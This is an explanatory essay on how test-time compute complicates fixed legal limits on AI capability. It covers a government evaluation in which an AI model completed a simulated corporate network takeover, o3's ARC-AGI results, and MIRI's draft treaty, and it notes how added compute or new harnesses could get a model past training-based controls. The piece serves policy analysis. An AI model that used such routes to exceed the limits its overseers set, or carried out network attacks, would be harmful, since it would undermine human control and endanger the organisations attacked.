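# Test-time compute and fixed limits on AI capability

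## Capability limits and test-time compute

Test-time compute, which many sources call inference compute, is the computation a trained AI model uses when it works on a task. On many hard problems, the same model does better with more test-time compute, so what it can do depends partly on how much its user is willing to spend. This complicates any law or treaty that sets a fixed line between permitted and prohibited AI, because someone has to decide which side of the line each model falls on.

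A cybersecurity test shows the difficulty. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which the company Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all of them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. A token is the unit of text a model reads or writes, somewhat shorter than a word on average, and a budget is the most test-time compute, tokens or money that a model may use on one task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested finished the course on a budget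 below 30 million tokens, so with a budget of 10 million, all ten of Mythos Preview's attempts would have failed.

Suppose a treaty prohibits AI systems that can take over a company network without human help. The same model, Mythos Preview, produced both results, so it is unclear whether it crosses that line. A tester might say that the model always had the ability and the small budget hid it. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that a failure may mean only that the model ran out of budget. That is sensible advice for testers, but it gives a legislator no budget at which to stop testing, since a larger one is always possible. AISI expected Mythos Preview to do better still beyond 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that a newer version's score reached a plateau within that budget, after which more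 test-time compute no longer raised it. Nobody could have known where the plateau was without paying for the long runs.

### What a token costs

A language model is a large network of numbers called parameters or weights. During training, developers feed it text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, the first and most compute-intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for use. After that, the weights normally stay fixed, and the model generates text one token at a time, adding each token to the text so far and computing the next from the result.

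The unit for all this is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. (FLOP/s, with which it is easily confused, is a rate per second.) Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into making a model. For running it there is a convenient rule of thumb: each token costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. The 2 comes from the arithmetic of the network, where each parameter multiplies an incoming number and the product goes into a running sum, so that there is one multiplication and one addition, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains. For a model with N parameters that processes T tokens,

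test-time compute ≈ 2 × N × T.

Many large models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, which uses only part of the network for each token. For these models, N counts only the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token.

*How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, assumes that OpenAI's GPT-4o had 100 billion active parameters (OpenAI has not published the number) and that a typical answer was 500 tokens, or about 400 words. That gives 2 × 100 billion × 500, or 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP. A high-end AI chip of the time, running at a realistic tenth of its top speed, would need about one second to do this.

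The rule leaves out the work of relating each new token to the text before it, which grows with the length of that text. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, uses the 2-FLOP term alone only for short texts, where this extra work is negligible. It becomes substantial for long texts. Epoch AI estimated that a short question uses 0.3 watt-hours of electricity, while one with 100,000 tokens of attached documents uses almost 40.

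Epoch AI's rule for training is 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, since the algorithm must also work out how to change each weight. Running a model has therefore used as much compute as training it once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it saw in training. All users together may well reach that point, but a single task does not come close. In a model with 100 billion active parameters, processing 100 million tokens takes roughly 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is 500,000 times as much. The compute that separates failure from success on The Last Ones would be too small to change a rounded training-compute figure.

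### Three ways to spend more

The simplest way to use more test-time compute is to let the model write more before it answers. Developers train reasoning models to produce a long chain of intermediate steps, made up of tokens charged at the usual price. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A system that answered at once said "sugar cube" and then fitted the clues to it. A reasoning system went through the clues, tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. The extra steps can add considerable time. When ARC Prize, an organisation that runs a puzzle benchmark, tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, on 400 puzzles, the run took 70 hours, compared with 30 minutes for the older GPT-4o.

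A user can also run the model many times on the same problem and pick one of the answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports o1's results on the AIME, a 15-problem mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and ranking 1,000 attempts with a separately trained scoring function raised it to 93%.

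The benefit of generating many candidate answers depends heavily on how the system chooses among them. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra training in programming in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system generated many more candidates than that, selected 50, and scored 213 points; choosing 50 at random would have scored about 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal line, without having to select candidates, because the contest's grader identified the best ones.

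Where such a grader exists, the figure that matters is coverage, the share of tasks for which at least one of many attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

If the 3 successes in 10 on The Last Ones are a rough estimate of p, five attempts would produce at least one success 83% of the time. An attacker would hardly need a scoring function to tell that the network has been compromised, though on a real network, failed attempts might alert the defenders. Repeated attempts don't help with a problem on which p is zero.

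Agents are models with tools such as a web browser or a command line. They act, look at the result and carry on, sometimes for hours. An agent uses its tokens on one long piece of work, in which it can notice a mistake and recover from it. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so agents need a way to condense their history. In experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary that replaced the earlier part, then continued working. Token budgets can become very large this way. AISI cites a test of rebuilding existing software from scratch, in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that would have taken a human engineer weeks.

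In practice people combine these methods. For example, AISI made ten attempts at The Last Ones, each a long agent run. Extra compute doesn't help with everything, though. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, AISI found that every model plateaued within its usual compute budget.

### The o1 chart

Researchers had studied trading training compute for test-time compute for some years, but the wider public learned of it on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1. The announcement included two scatter plots of accuracy on the AIME. In the first, accuracy rose as OpenAI put more compute into reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers. In the second, it rose about as steadily when the finished model used more compute on each problem. The second plot was the novel one, because until then a buyer could reasonably think of a model as having one level of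 ability, which the developer had fixed in training.

Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, and this is easy to misread. On an ordinary axis each step to the right adds the same amount. On a logarithmic one each step multiplies by the same amount, often by ten, which is one order of magnitude. A straight line on such a chart means

score ≈ a + b × log<sub>10</sub>(compute),

where b is the number of points that each tenfold increase buys. Say that b is 20 and that a model scores 40% for one dollar. It will score 60% for ten dollars and 80% for a hundred. The first 20 points cost nine dollars more and the next 20 cost ninety. The line cannot stay straight forever, since no score exceeds 100%, and over a wide enough range it bends into an S.

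Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) takes a cool view of charts like this one. A straight line on them looks like healthy progress, yet costs are rising exponentially for constant gains, which is also what happens when someone simply runs a model over and over. OpenAI's axes carried no numbers, so outsiders could not tell how much better than plain repetition o1 was. (The results of its successor, o3, on the ARC-AGI puzzles soon supplied a chart with prices on it.)

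That is a fair verdict on the technology, but it is less reassuring to anyone who has to enforce a capability limit, because a cost that grows exponentially can start very low. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found the same pattern on its shorter hacking exercises, where each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate. At 50 million tokens, the average attempt still cost only around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 25 times as many, which would be enough to move it across a threshold in a risk assessment.

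### Duties, prohibitions and five places for a line

A threshold, one of two kinds of legal limit, triggers duties for a developer whose model passes it. The developer has to test the model, report on it or protect it better, and may then carry on. The EU's figure of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is a threshold. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes the reasoning behind such figures, which is that capability has tended to grow with training compute, so a compute figure can stand in for capability while sparing most of the industry from regulation.

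The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely, has drafted an international agreement with both a threshold for oversight and a ceiling that prohibits larger training runs. According to the summary in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would need declaration, approval and oversight, and runs above 10<sup>24</sup> would be banned. Such a ban is meant to limit capability. A capability ceiling would do this directly, by setting a legal limit on what an AI system may be able to do.

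Errors do more harm in a ceiling than in a threshold that triggers extra duties. If such a threshold is too low, some harmless models get unnecessary paperwork, and if it is slightly too high, other duties may still cover the models it misses. A misplaced ceiling either bans something harmless or permits what it was meant to prevent. Test-time compute makes such errors more likely because the developer settles training compute once, before release, whereas users choose test-time compute for each task, possibly long after a regulator has approved the model. *The Inference Gap* calls one form of this an "evaluation staleness gap", in which safety tests at a fixed budget miss abilities that appear only when the model reasons for longer. Basing the limit on test-time compute instead creates a different problem, because existing thresholds single out dangerous objects, as Forethought's *Inference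 Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out, and the new limit would depend on how people use the object.

A legal limit on AI could apply to any of five things, and the choice among them depends largely on how far extra computation raises a fixed model's capability and whether anyone can count and limit that computation. A limit on training compute would prohibit a model if training it took more than a set number of FLOP, regardless of how it later performed on The Last Ones. A limit on test-time compute would cap the tokens or FLOP that anyone may use to run a model. A limit on price per task would prohibit a model that could take over the network for less than a stated sum of money. A limit on capability at any budget would prohibit every model that could reach step 32 with some amount of test-time compute, however large. For a limit on capability at a stated budget, legislators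 would write the budget into law, say 100 million tokens, and regulators would judge each model by what it achieved within that budget.

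## OpenAI's o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles

In December 2024, three months after the o1 chart, ARC Prize tested an early version of OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, at two levels of test-time compute. On a set of 100 puzzles, o3 scored 75.7% at the lower level and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. The extra compute took it past the 85% required for the grand prize in ARC Prize's contest, though o3 could not have won because the contest is for efficient, open-source programs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the attempts, tokens and prices behind both scores, so these results can be examined much more closely than those in OpenAI's o1 chart, which had unnumbered axes.

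### The puzzles

ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a collection of puzzles that the researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every enclosed space with yellow, or to extend each line until it meets an obstacle. Each puzzle has its own rule, as Vakde notes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, though the rules draw on a shared set of concepts. ARC Prize keeps some puzzles unpublished to check whether a system has merely learned the public ones.

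People can solve these puzzles without training. ARC Prize paid them about $5 a puzzle. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set released in March 2025, people average 60%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, and untrained people have solved every puzzle in it. Language models did very badly for years. GPT-3 scored 0% on the original set in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although crude programs that tried out possible rules could reach up to 50%.

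### Six attempts and 1,024

OpenAI chose the two settings for the December test. The rows below on attempts, tokens and time are for the 100 unpublished puzzles. The tokens per puzzle and per attempt come from dividing ARC Prize's totals.

| | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Tokens per attempt | about 56,000 | about 56,000 |
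| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Score on 100 unpublished puzzles | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score on 400 public puzzles | 82.8% | 91.5% |

The attempts were equally long at both settings, so all of the extra compute went into making more of them. OpenAI did not say how the system got from 1,024 attempts to one answer. ARC Prize speculated that a second model judged the candidates, and its later survey, *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, describes the general technique as running a model in a loop and taking a vote. The 87.5% counts only puzzles where the system chose a correct answer, so it does not measure coverage.

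The repeated attempts solved about 12 more puzzles out of 100, which halved the failures. A factor of 172 is 2.2 orders of magnitude, so each tenfold increase added about 5 points if the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which two results cannot show. About 9% of the public puzzles stayed unsolved after 1,024 attempts each, and ARC Prize describes these as straightforward for people. On some of them, o3's chance of success per attempt may have been zero, or too low for any practical number of attempts to help.

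OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and gave no further details. The test used different puzzles, but Vakde points out that the training set contains every concept they require. ARC Prize had no version without this training to compare, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 75.7% came from it. The gap between the two settings is better evidence of the effect of compute, because the model had the same training in both. But the training may have contributed to that gap too, since extra attempts help only if some are good, and a model that had never seen the format might have produced a thousand bad ones.

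ARC Prize credited the model's design more than the compute. It argued that nobody could have reached these scores by spending more on GPT-4. The earlier results support this, since several years of larger models had raised the score by only five points. More test-time compute raised o3's score from 75.7% to 87.5%, but OpenAI's training methods enabled o3 to use that compute.

### The computation behind one puzzle

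The rule of 2 FLOP per parameter gives a rough figure for the higher setting. If o3 had 100 billion active parameters, each token took 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP, and one puzzle took

57 million tokens × 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token ≈ 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP.

The token count comes from ARC Prize. OpenAI has not published o3's parameter count, so the calculation assumes 100 billion, the number Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4o. With 30 billion active parameters, the estimate would be about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup>, and with 300 billion, about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup>. The rule probably also understates the true figure somewhat because attempts of 56,000 tokens are so long.

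A chip that takes one second to produce an ordinary GPT-4o answer would take about 32 hours on this puzzle. The test took under 14 minutes per puzzle, which implies that well over a hundred such chips were working at once. Independent attempts are easy to run in parallel, which is why 170 times the tokens took only ten times as long. All 100 puzzles together took about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, a thousandth of the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at which MIRI's draft agreement would ban a training run.

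On the same assumption, the lower setting used about 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per puzzle, so a cap on test-time compute meant to keep o3 below 85% would have had to fall between that and 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. The cap would also have had to apply to the total compute across all of one user's attempts at a puzzle. A cap on the length of a single run would have had no effect, since no run at the higher setting was longer than usual.

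### Three prices for the same run

ARC Prize could count the tokens, but it had to estimate their price because OpenAI had not yet put o3 on sale. It first estimated that the higher setting cost about $3,000 a puzzle. In March 2025 it based a new estimate on the prices of o1-pro, another OpenAI model, which raised the figure to nearer $30,000, as Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think*. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, explained that o1-pro was the closer match to o3 in its use of test-time compute. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to OpenAI's price for o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, which lowered the estimate to $4,560.

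The implied price per million tokens went from about $50 to more than $500, then to $80, though the run was the same and used 57 million tokens per puzzle. All three figures are retail prices for products that ARC Prize thought comparable, so none of them shows what the run cost OpenAI. Any limit based on price per task would have to specify which price to use, and here that choice changed the result by a factor of ten.

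The price changes also affected whether o3 met the cost limit on ARC Prize's public leaderboard, which was $10,000 for a whole run. The 75.7% result qualified in December 2024. In the June 2025 survey, the same setting costs $200 a puzzle, so the 100 puzzles would have cost $20,000, double the limit. After the second repricing, it costs $26 a puzzle, or $2,680 for the set, which is well within the limit again.

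According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. The higher setting was far over that limit. Even at $3,000 a puzzle, the whole run cost $300,000. ARC Prize removed the result after the March revision, and the leaderboard then showed no score above 75.7% for this model. The limit is reasonable for a contest about efficiency, but it hides the most expensive results, which may matter most for finding out whether a model has a dangerous capability.

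At the latest prices, the additional compute cost about $453,000 and solved about 12 more puzzles, or roughly $38,000 per puzzle. A person would have solved each one for $5, so no buyer would pay that much for the compute, but one might for a task that no available person can do.

### The o3 that went on sale

The version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 did much worse than the December 2024 version. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the public version scored 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, while the December version scored 75.7% at its lower setting. The public version scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

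The o3 that OpenAI released was a different model from the one it had previewed. The Decoder reports that it was smaller and had a different architecture. OpenAI had also adapted it for chat and images, had not trained it directly on the ARC puzzles, and did not offer as much test-time compute as the preview had used. Because so much changed at once, no single change can be identified as the cause of the lower score. A regulator who tested only the product would have recorded 53% for o3, four months after OpenAI demonstrated 87.5% with a version it never sold.

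In April, o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles at the high setting, and the rest failed or timed out. It got 82% of the 37 right. ARC Prize refused to treat this as a score, because the answers that came back early were more often correct and the missing puzzles tended to be hard ones. In the June survey the high setting scored 60.8%, so the partial result would have overstated it by 21 points. Long runs fail more often than short ones, so a test with a large compute budget can overstate performance unless the tester counts every unfinished task as a failure or waits for it to finish.

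The released o3 gained about 20 points between its low and high settings with its weights unchanged, more than the preview gained from 172 times the compute. The high setting cost 50 cents a puzzle. Spending more did not always help, since o3-pro cost $4.16 a puzzle and scored 59.3%, slightly less than o3. ARC Prize observes on its leaderboard that a model's score typically levels off as its reasoning time increases.

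### A cheaper 90%

By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 90.5% on the original puzzles, at least matching the o3 preview's best score, at roughly 390 times lower cost, according to OpenAI's figures in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. If the preview cost $4,560 a puzzle, GPT-5.2 Pro cost about $12, still more than ARC Prize paid people.

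The 390-fold improvement depends on which price estimate is used. It would be about 260-fold measured from the first estimate of $3,000, and about 2,600-fold from $30,000. It also compares two different models, so it does not show that the December 2024 computation itself became 390 times cheaper. That may not matter much for a limit on capability, because a would-be offender needs only the result, and within a year the cost of that result fell from thousands of dollars to about $12.

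Scores on both versions of the test have since come close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the leading models of November 2026 all at 98.5% on the original puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, the best system in the June 2025 survey scored 8.6% at $1.93 a puzzle. GPT-5.2 Thinking reached 52.9% in December 2025, and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November 2026. A test with scores this close to the maximum can no longer show what more compute would add.

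These results may be weak evidence of ability at other work, because specialised programs with no other abilities can also do well. Vakde trained a small network from scratch, using only ARC puzzles, in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. It solved 44% of the public set for 67 cents in total. The released o3, which can write software and discuss medicine, had scored 41% on the unpublished set at its low setting. As early as December 2024, a combination of cheap contest entries could score 81%. The same is true at a higher level in the ARC-AGI-2 contest, where the 2025 winner scored 24% at 20 cents a puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with 91.25%, using a program that anyone can download and run offline.

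The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes how developers of general models now also tune their systems to ARC's particular logic. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model could break into a network or design a pathogen. The o3 test does show that a fixed model's result on a demanding task can depend heavily on the compute budget. But a regulator cannot infer from it how steeply results would improve with more compute on a task that people want to prohibit, where there may be no practice set and failed attempts may have consequences.

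### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

ARC Prize's third set, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of colours and a list of permitted moves, and has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score compares the player's number of moves with the number people needed the first time they played. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that 100% means a system finished every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline. The best model scored 0.51% at launch. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September, and GPT-6.2 scored 100% in November.

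These scores depend on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and keeps track of what has happened. In ARC Prize's standard harness the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write down. A second harness uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the total cost of a run for each combination of harness and reasoning effort:

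| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Developer's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

For comparison, ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

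With o3, the better score cost more. On these games, Astra's highest effort setting was the cheapest in both columns. In the left column, it cost little more than half as much as no reasoning and scored far better. This is probably because a model that reasons too little makes many useless moves, each of which uses tokens. At maximum effort, with the developer's features, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. A regulator could not have capped Astra's ability simply by forbidding the higher effort settings, and on these games doing so would have raised the cost.

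Other groups achieved equally large gains without retraining any models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose to 38.3% when the model could retain its reasoning and condense its history. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan, and reached 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Part of that gain came from extra compute, since they ran the weaker model first, repeated any game that scored below 80 with the stronger one and kept the better result. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with its own agent system. The public games seem easier than the unpublished ones (GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% on the public games and 8% on the unpublished ones in the ordinary setup), but that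 difference is far too small to account for these gains.

The newest models still score much higher with the developer's features than in the standard harness. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with those features and 70.3% in the standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Chollet accepts that developers will use different settings, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Such reporting is enough for a leaderboard, where anyone can read the conditions next to the score. A legal test would have to fix the harness and the budget in advance, but someone who wrote a better harness the following month could get more out of the approved model for less money.

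## The view that limits on training are enough

Extra test-time compute raised o3's score on the ARC puzzles, but ARC Prize doubted that any amount of it would have done the same for GPT-4. People who want to limit training but not the use of finished models rely on this claim about GPT-4. If training sets a limit on a model's capability, however long the model runs, regulators can control capability by controlling training, without monitoring how people use models.

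### Stopping a model before it exists

The argument for limiting training is mostly about timing. In a post explaining the figures in its draft agreement, MIRI grants that a limit on capability itself would be better. But developers find out what a model can do only after they have trained it, and by then it may be impossible to contain. They can estimate the FLOP of a training run in advance, so an inspector can refuse permission before the run starts.

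Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier training runs, predict how much a larger run will reduce a model's errors in predicting text. Nobody can yet forecast capability in the same way. MIRI points out that someone would still have to work out which abilities come with a lower error rate. The formulas also assume fixed algorithms and data, but both are improving quickly.

Training is also easier to check than use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft by MIRI researchers, argues that large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and that inspectors can tell far more easily whether someone is making a new AI than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous. The same model on the same chips might be writing advertisements or planning an attack,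 and an inspector would have to look at the output to know which.

How well this works depends on the size of the run. MIRI associates a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP with about 100,000 chips and one of 10<sup>24</sup> with about 1,000. The smaller run would cost around a million dollars, and at the speeds MIRI assumes, 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would finish it in 12 days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 such chips, but are unsure about one with 1,000. MIRI accepts that a higher limit would be easier to police, but gave this little weight when it chose its figures.

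Whether training limits what test-time compute can add is an empirical question. Ruiloba Portilla found that models trained with more compute scored higher at every test-time budget, and that in every release period extra tokens eventually stopped helping. This view requires both findings to hold. If extra tokens never stopped helping, a small model with a large enough budget could match any larger one.

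### MIRI's draft agreement

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its rules on training depend on the size of each run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No oversight |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only |
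| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |

The coalition's technical body could pause a monitored run that showed worrying capabilities, and could make exceptions for work such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. The commentary on the middle band contradicts the article, because the commentary describes reporting without approval.

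Scher and colleagues chose 10<sup>24</sup> because it is slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which used 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. They did not think those models were dangerous in the relevant sense, but wanted to leave some room for algorithms to improve. Hobbyists would not reach the lower figure of 10<sup>22</sup> by accident, since it takes a week on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft would leave unmonitored.

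MIRI calls the 10<sup>24</sup> limit a gamble that this much compute, with the algorithms and data available when the agreement starts, is too little to train a superintelligence. It acknowledges how little anyone knows about this, and argues for a low limit by comparing the situation to driving in fog with a cliff somewhere ahead, where the driver should brake.

The separate limit on post-training deals with models that already exist. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, many of them with published weights. Scher and colleagues reason that nobody can stop people from running these models, but that governments could prevent large modifications. The draft therefore treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. The limit is very strict by industry standards. Ord estimates that xAI used about 10<sup>26</sup>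 FLOP to post-train Grok 4, a thousand times the limit.

MIRI does not think limits on training would be enough by themselves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would achieve what takes 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips.

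The research rules are less clear about ways to improve a model's performance without retraining it. The commentary says the ban would need to cover advances in inference algorithms. But the article refers to methods for *training* general-purpose systems, and the draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes those that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting. The harnesses that greatly raised scores on ARC-AGI-3 didn't change parameters either, so a lawyer could argue that the draft permits research on them.

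Scher and colleagues would let existing models keep running to preserve their economic benefits. This is safe only if the agreement comes early enough. They acknowledge that if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, or one that could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well, and that "controls on inference would require more invasive measures". In August 2025, they thought it wasn't obvious that any existing model was that capable.

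That judgement has to be made again for each new model. If the draft came into force now, its training limits would not stop anyone with access to Mythos Preview from running it for 100 million tokens, the amount it used to take over AISI's simulated network, or for a billion. MIRI could accept this, since its aim is to prevent superintelligence. A treaty meant to prohibit automated attacks on company networks would need more than limits on training.

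### What current laws count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines how the Act counts this compute. The total is cumulative and includes all compute the developer uses before deployment to make the model more capable, such as for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset) and generating synthetic data (training material written by a model). The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities warrant it.

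California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that most of the duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The legislators seem to have expected the threshold to become outdated. ZwillGen reports that the law requires an annual review of its definitions and recommends that future legislation on smaller systems look beyond computing power.

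New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It originally covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of over $100 million. As A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains, it also covered any model a developer distilled from one of these, which means using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. An amendment in March 2026 brought the law close to California's and removed both the cost test and the distillation clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

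None of these totals includes the compute used to run a finished model. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude this about the AI Act, and California's list ends with modifications to the model, which running it doesn't involve. Under the EU's code of practice, developers are expected to account for test-time compute, but only after the training figure has determined which models the duties cover. A model trained with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP stays below the EU's threshold whether its users spend a cent or a million dollars on each question.

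### Ten thousand times more compute

Ord's best-known objection to training thresholds is a numerical example. A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP might, with 10,000 times more test-time compute, perform like one trained with 10<sup>27</sup>. The earlier version of the argument from Forethought contains a rule of thumb that gives nearly the same answer:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra test-time compute.

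A factor of 10,000 is four orders of magnitude, so the exponent is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, which gives about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

This much extra compute is cheap for a single task. In a model with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V3, an answer of 500 tokens takes about 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP. Ten thousand times as much is 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, which would take one high-end chip about an hour at the speed that Epoch AI considered realistic. A company could not afford this for every customer, but someone who wanted help with one weapon could. Ord notes that this kind of misuse becomes easier even as stolen or published weights become less valuable to ordinary businesses.

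The rule of thumb is not much disputed, since Ruiloba Portilla measured almost the same exchange rate, but there is disagreement about how far it holds. Ord accepts that current techniques often reach a plateau, but expects developers to keep raising it. Ord's example is o3, which used 10,000 times more compute than OpenAI's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. This is weak support, because o3 and o1-mini are different models, and the o3 preview's two settings differed in compute by a factor of only 172. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that diminishing returns slightly undermine Ord's example, but still thinks thresholds should allow for some jump in capability.

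MIRI's limit already leaves some room for this, since 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is at least two orders of magnitude below the total training compute used for Grok 4. On tasks where Ord's rule holds, though, about 700 times more test-time compute would make up for two orders of magnitude less training compute, bringing a permitted new model up to roughly the 2025 frontier. MIRI would probably consider this tolerable, because it hopes that the truly dangerous level is higher.

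The models that predate the agreement are a bigger problem for the draft. MIRI's *Summary* says about 30 models had been trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by 2025. Their owners could run them with as much compute as they liked, so in practice the most capable AI under the agreement would be the best of the old models, run with enough test-time compute to reach its plateau. The 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP limit on new training would not affect that model's capability.

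### Repairs to the training thresholds

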